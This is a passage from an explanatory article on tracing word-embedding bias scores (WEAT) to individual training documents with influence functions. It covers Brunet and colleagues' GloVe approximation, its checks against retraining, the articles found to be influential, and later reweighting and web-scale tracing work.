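The curvature comes from a table called the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every number in the model. For each word, GloVe learns a word vector, a context vector (for the word's role as a neighbour) and two bias terms. In the newspaper model these add up to 86 million numbers, so the Hessian would have about 7 quadrillion entries.

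Brunet and colleagues avoid this by holding the context vectors and the bias terms fixed. Each word's vector then depends only on that word's counts, and the Hessian splits into one block per word. In the newspaper model, each block is 200 by 200. The science and arts test uses 32 words, so it needs only 32 blocks of 40,000 numbers each.

The calculation for one document goes as follows:

1. Count the co-occurrences in the document and subtract them from the table for the corpus, which is simply the sum of the documents' tables.
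2. For each test word i whose counts have changed, estimate a new vector: w′ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ (g′ᵢ − gᵢ).
3. Leave all other vectors as they are.
4. Recompute WEAT and subtract the result from the original score.

In the formula, Hᵢ is the word's block and gᵢ is its slope:

Hᵢ = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) uⱼuⱼᵀ

gᵢ = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ) uⱼ

Both sums run over the word's neighbours j. The uⱼ are the context vectors, bᵢ and cⱼ are the bias terms, and f is GloVe's weight for a count. The slope g′ᵢ uses the reduced counts.

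Suppose each vector has only one number, every context vector is 1 and all bias terms are 0. A rare word has five neighbours, each with a count of 10, so its vector is ln 10, or 2.30. Removing a document cuts one of those counts to 5. The formula predicts that the vector will fall by 0.082, while an exact refit lowers it by 0.090. The prediction is a little low because Hᵢ still uses the old weights. For a common word with 100 neighbours, each with a count of 1,000, losing five co-occurrences changes the vector by only 0.00005.

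Retraining would also change the context vectors, and experiments are needed to determine whether it is safe to ignore this. Vallebueno and colleagues later treated the context vectors as fixed in GloVe-V, for the same reason.

### Checking the estimates against retraining

Brunet and colleagues used two corpora and two WEATs. The scores below are averages over ten training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

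| | Simple English Wikipedia | *New York Times*, 1987–2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 29,344 | 1,412,846 |
| Tokens (millions) | 17 | 976 |
| Vocabulary | 44,806 | 213,687 |
| Numbers per vector | 75 | 200 |
| Science and arts, male and female | 0.96 ± 0.15 | 1.14 ± 0.12 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.11 ± 0.21 | 1.32 ± 0.06 |

The variation between runs is far larger than the effect of a typical document, so they could not check documents one at a time. Instead they removed sets of documents with the highest estimates, sets with the lowest, and random sets. The targeted sets ranged from 10 to 1,000 documents for Wikipedia and from 100 to 10,000 for the *Times*. After removing each set, they trained five new models on the remaining documents.

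The predicted and actual scores agreed closely, with r² between 0.986 and 0.997 across the four combinations of corpus and test. Each r² comes from only ten sets, all made up of documents with extreme estimates, which makes a high value easier to reach. The results show that the method finds influential documents and roughly estimates their combined effect, but not that it ranks ordinary documents correctly. The method also underestimated the change when removing documents reversed the sign of the score, though it still put the sets in the right order.

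Removing random sets of documents changed a score significantly at the 5 per cent level in two of 36 cases, about as many as chance would produce. Removing targeted sets did so in 38 of 40 cases, and the two exceptions had only ten documents each. The contrast is clearest for the *Times*, where removing 10,000 random articles had no significant effect in any of six attempts, but removing the 1,000 articles that most raised the science and arts score (0.07 per cent of the corpus) reversed it.

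A simpler method is to look for documents that change a WEAT score computed from the counts instead of the vectors, using PMI with negative values set to zero. Brunet and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia. The table shows how much the science and arts score changed in retrained GloVe vectors after they removed the documents found with each method. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the score changed sign.

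| Aim and number of documents removed | Picked from counts (%) | Picked by influence (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the score, 10 | −4 | −40 |
| Lower the score, 30 | −23 | −57 |
| Lower the score, 100 | −50 | −147 |
| Lower the score, 300 | −67 | −187 |
| Raise the score, 10 | −0.5 | 32 |
| Raise the score, 30 | 20 | 53 |
| Raise the score, 100 | 15 | 79 |
| Raise the score, 300 | 47 | 84 |

The 4 per cent fall is about the size of the remaining random error, so the ten documents picked from counts may have had no effect. But the comparison favours the influence method, since only that method was built to predict GloVe. It doesn't show that counts are a poor way to pick documents for other purposes.

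The choice of documents carries over at least partly from GloVe to another algorithm, word2vec. On the full *Times* corpus, word2vec (in its CBOW version) had a science and arts score of 1.35. Removing the 10,000 articles that most raised GloVe's score, less than 1 per cent of the corpus, lowered word2vec's score to 0.11 without significantly changing its accuracy on analogies.

### What the influential articles are about

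No single article has much effect on the bias score, and the largest estimated effects in the *Times* are about half a per cent of the science and arts score. Brunet and colleagues list the 50 most influential articles, and the influence of most of them is easy to understand. Obituaries of male astronomers raise the score, as does a report on 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all men. An article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy lowers it.

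Some of the influential articles contain none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms of them alongside some of the gender words. These articles affect the bias score through second-order association, by changing the vectors of the gender words. A search for pages with both *science* and *he* would miss them.

Thirteen of the 50 titles on the list contain *astronomy*, *astronomer* or *astronomers*. Many of the influential articles contain *astronomy* or *hers*, the rarest science word and the rarest female word in the test. As in the one-dimensional example, a few documents can move a rare word's vector a long way. Across the test words, the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in how far the removals shifted its vector.

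Four of the 25 articles that most lower the score, including the top one, concern hormone therapy or estrogen. This is probably because a large trial of hormone therapy was called HERS, which looks the same as the pronoun in lowercase text. The corpus was evidently in lowercase, since the test words include *einstein* and *nasa*. Reports on the trial would put *hers* near words like *study* and *researchers*, which would link a female word to science and so lower the measured gender bias of the *Times*.

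### What the removals prove

The removals are an experiment, so they are better evidence of cause than comparisons between finished vectors. The algorithm, settings and word lists stayed the same, and random removals of the same size had little effect. The content of the removed documents must therefore have changed the score.

It would be wrong to conclude that 0.07 per cent of the articles contained all the bias. A score is a balance between documents that raise it and documents that lower it. Suppose the upward effects in a corpus add up to 5.0 and the downward effects to 3.9, which leaves a score of 1.1. Removing documents worth 1.2 of the upward effects reverses the score, although 3.8 of the original 5.0 is still there. (Real effects don't add up exactly, but Brunet and colleagues found that they come close.)

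The size of the effect also depends partly on the algorithm and the measure. The same removals had a weaker effect on word2vec than on GloVe, and an average over eight words gives *hers* as much weight as *she*. Removing every article about HERS would also make *hers* rarer, and a change in frequency alone can shift a WEAT score. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with ideal skip-gram vectors and one gender word on each side, WEAT gives an unbiased word a neutral score only if the two gender words are equally common.

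For the same reason, removing documents may improve the bias score more than it reduces the bias in the embedding. If the new score is low mainly because *hers* and *astronomy* have moved, *mother* may be as far from *biology* as before. Brunet and colleagues also checked a different bias measure, which places words along a line from female to male, and it changed in the expected direction. But they built that line from the same gender words and placed the same science and arts words on it. A stronger check would choose the documents using one word list and measure the result using another with no words in common.

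### Reweighting and fine-tuning

Two later methods keep the documents but change how much weight each one gets. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021) borrows source criticism from historians, who trust some sources less than others. The method multiplies each document's counts by its differential bias and subtracts the result from the corpus table, so a weight of 0.3 removes 30 per cent of a document's counts and a weight of −0.3 adds 30 per cent. It then updates the vectors with Brunet and colleagues' formula.

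On Simple English Wikipedia, the science and arts score fell from 0.577 to 0.461 and the instruments and weapons score fell from 1.04 to 0.964, averaged over ten trials. Accuracy on analogies stayed at about 35 per cent. These reductions are modest, and McGovern reports no significance tests. The starting scores are also puzzling, because Brunet and colleagues got 0.957 and 0.108 from a corpus with exactly the same number of documents and tokens. McGovern does not explain the gap between 0.108 and 1.04, which is too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

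The method has to start again for each word list, as McGovern points out. It also updates only the vectors of the test words, which for science and arts means 32 words out of 44,806. The repair therefore applies to the bias score almost by construction, and words outside the test, such as *scientist*, keep their original vectors.

Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, extended influence functions to skip-gram. The usual formula assumes that the model has the same goal in training and in testing. Skip-gram trains on predicting neighbours, while the quantity of interest here is WEAT. Silva and colleagues show that the formula still holds if the slope of the WEAT score replaces the slope of the test loss:

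influence of sentence z = −(slope of WEAT)ᵀ H⁻¹ (slope of the training loss on z)

They applied it to 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, each consisting of a sentence with a point of view and a neutral rewrite. To reduce the bias, they trained the model further on sentences that lower the score and reversed the training steps for sentences that raise it. These are the effect sizes before and after:

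| Test | Original sentences, before | After | Neutral rewrites, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender and career | 0.48 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Gender and mathematics | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| Gender and arts | −0.43 | 0.01 | −0.82 | −0.11 |
| Race and pleasantness | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.55 | −0.07 |

Rewriting sentences to be neutral did not remove the associations, and those for mathematics and the arts were stronger in the neutral versions. A sentence such as "Harris left NASA but he continued in research" is neutral, but *he* still appears near words about science.

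The near-zero scores after correction are less impressive than they look. For race, Silva and colleagues used only five sentences, which can't have caused the original bias but can cancel it if repeated often enough. Applying the career correction 1,000 times pushed that score past zero, reversing the measured bias. The sentences that lower a score are often lopsided themselves. For example, one about the violinist Joshua Bell counters the link between men and careers by associating a man's name with music.

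The method is more useful for finding unexpected sources. Definitions of Islamophobia and Jewish self-hatred were among the most influential sentences for the race test, although they mention none of the names in the test. In these vectors, African American names were twice as similar to the religious terms as European American names were (0.12 against 0.06), so linking religion with *hatred* also affected the names. However, Silva and colleagues used only artificial clusters of points when they compared their influence estimates with retraining, so their sentence rankings are less well supported than those of Brunet and colleagues.

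### Tracing at the scale of the web

Nobody appears to have traced an association bias score through a whole web crawl. The nearest work, on language models, shows that the size of a crawl alone no longer prevents this. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers through all of C4, split into 365 million passages totaling 160 billion tokens. They compressed each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, stored it once and compared it with thousands of queries.

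Chang and colleagues traced facts, such as the country a college is in. The passages with the most influence on an answer often did not state the fact, and keyword search was better at finding passages that did. Similarly, some *Times* articles affect the science score without containing a science word. Retraining the model to check the results would have taken too much computing, so they trained it for one extra step on a passage and measured how much more likely the answer became.

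In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small models on controlled selections of text. They found that passages with high influence scores were relevant on average, but did not always have the property under study. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports weaker results for toxic language. Removing up to 10 per cent of a small model's training data, chosen by standard influence functions, cut toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half cut it by a third and damaged the model. These effects are much weaker than the reversal of a WEAT score with 0.07 per cent of the articles, perhaps because a WEAT depends on a few dozen words while a language model can be toxic in many ways.

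Another approach is to edit the text instead of scoring it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions, then repeated a short stretch of training for two language models. The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences shrank in both. The same edit would suit static embeddings well, because it changes which pronouns appear with a profession without removing any documents.

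### What a trace on Common Crawl would need

To apply the method of Brunet and colleagues to web vectors, a researcher would need:

- the exact list of pages in the corpus, including which lines survived cleaning
- the original software and settings for extracting, deduplicating and tokenizing the text, so that each page's counts match what it added to the total
- the full co-occurrence table, or at least the rows for the test words
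- the trained word vectors, context vectors and bias terms, stored separately

The arithmetic would be manageable, because with 300-dimensional vectors each block has 90,000 numbers, and the science and arts test still needs only 32 blocks. Going through all the pages would be the slow part.

The 2014 GloVe vectors don't meet these requirements, since their crawls and processing are undocumented and Stanford published only the summed vectors. Counting words in another crawl from the period would trace a different corpus. The fastText vectors come from a known crawl, but the approximation was built for GloVe.

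The 2024 GloVe vectors come closer. According to *Dolma* (2024), the part of that corpus taken directly from Common Crawl comes from crawls between 2020 and 2023, and its document labels lead back to the original pages in Common Crawl's files. The C4 part comes from the April 2019 crawl, and its pages can be traced by their web addresses. Carlson and colleagues used 5 per cent of the Common Crawl part and 40 per cent of the C4 part, but they don't list which documents they used. They also built a separate co-occurrence table for each source before merging them, so anyone with those tables could leave out Reddit, retrain and see how the scores change. Retraining is necessary because Reddit's share is too large for the approximation, but it would only have to be done once and would need no new counting.

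Removing documents one at a time can hide the effect of copied text. Suppose 1,000 copies of a passage supply half of the co-occurrences of *midwife* and *she*. Removing all the copies halves that count, but removing one lowers it by only 0.05 per cent. A trace on a crawl should therefore treat all copies of a passage as one document, and should also give results for whole websites.
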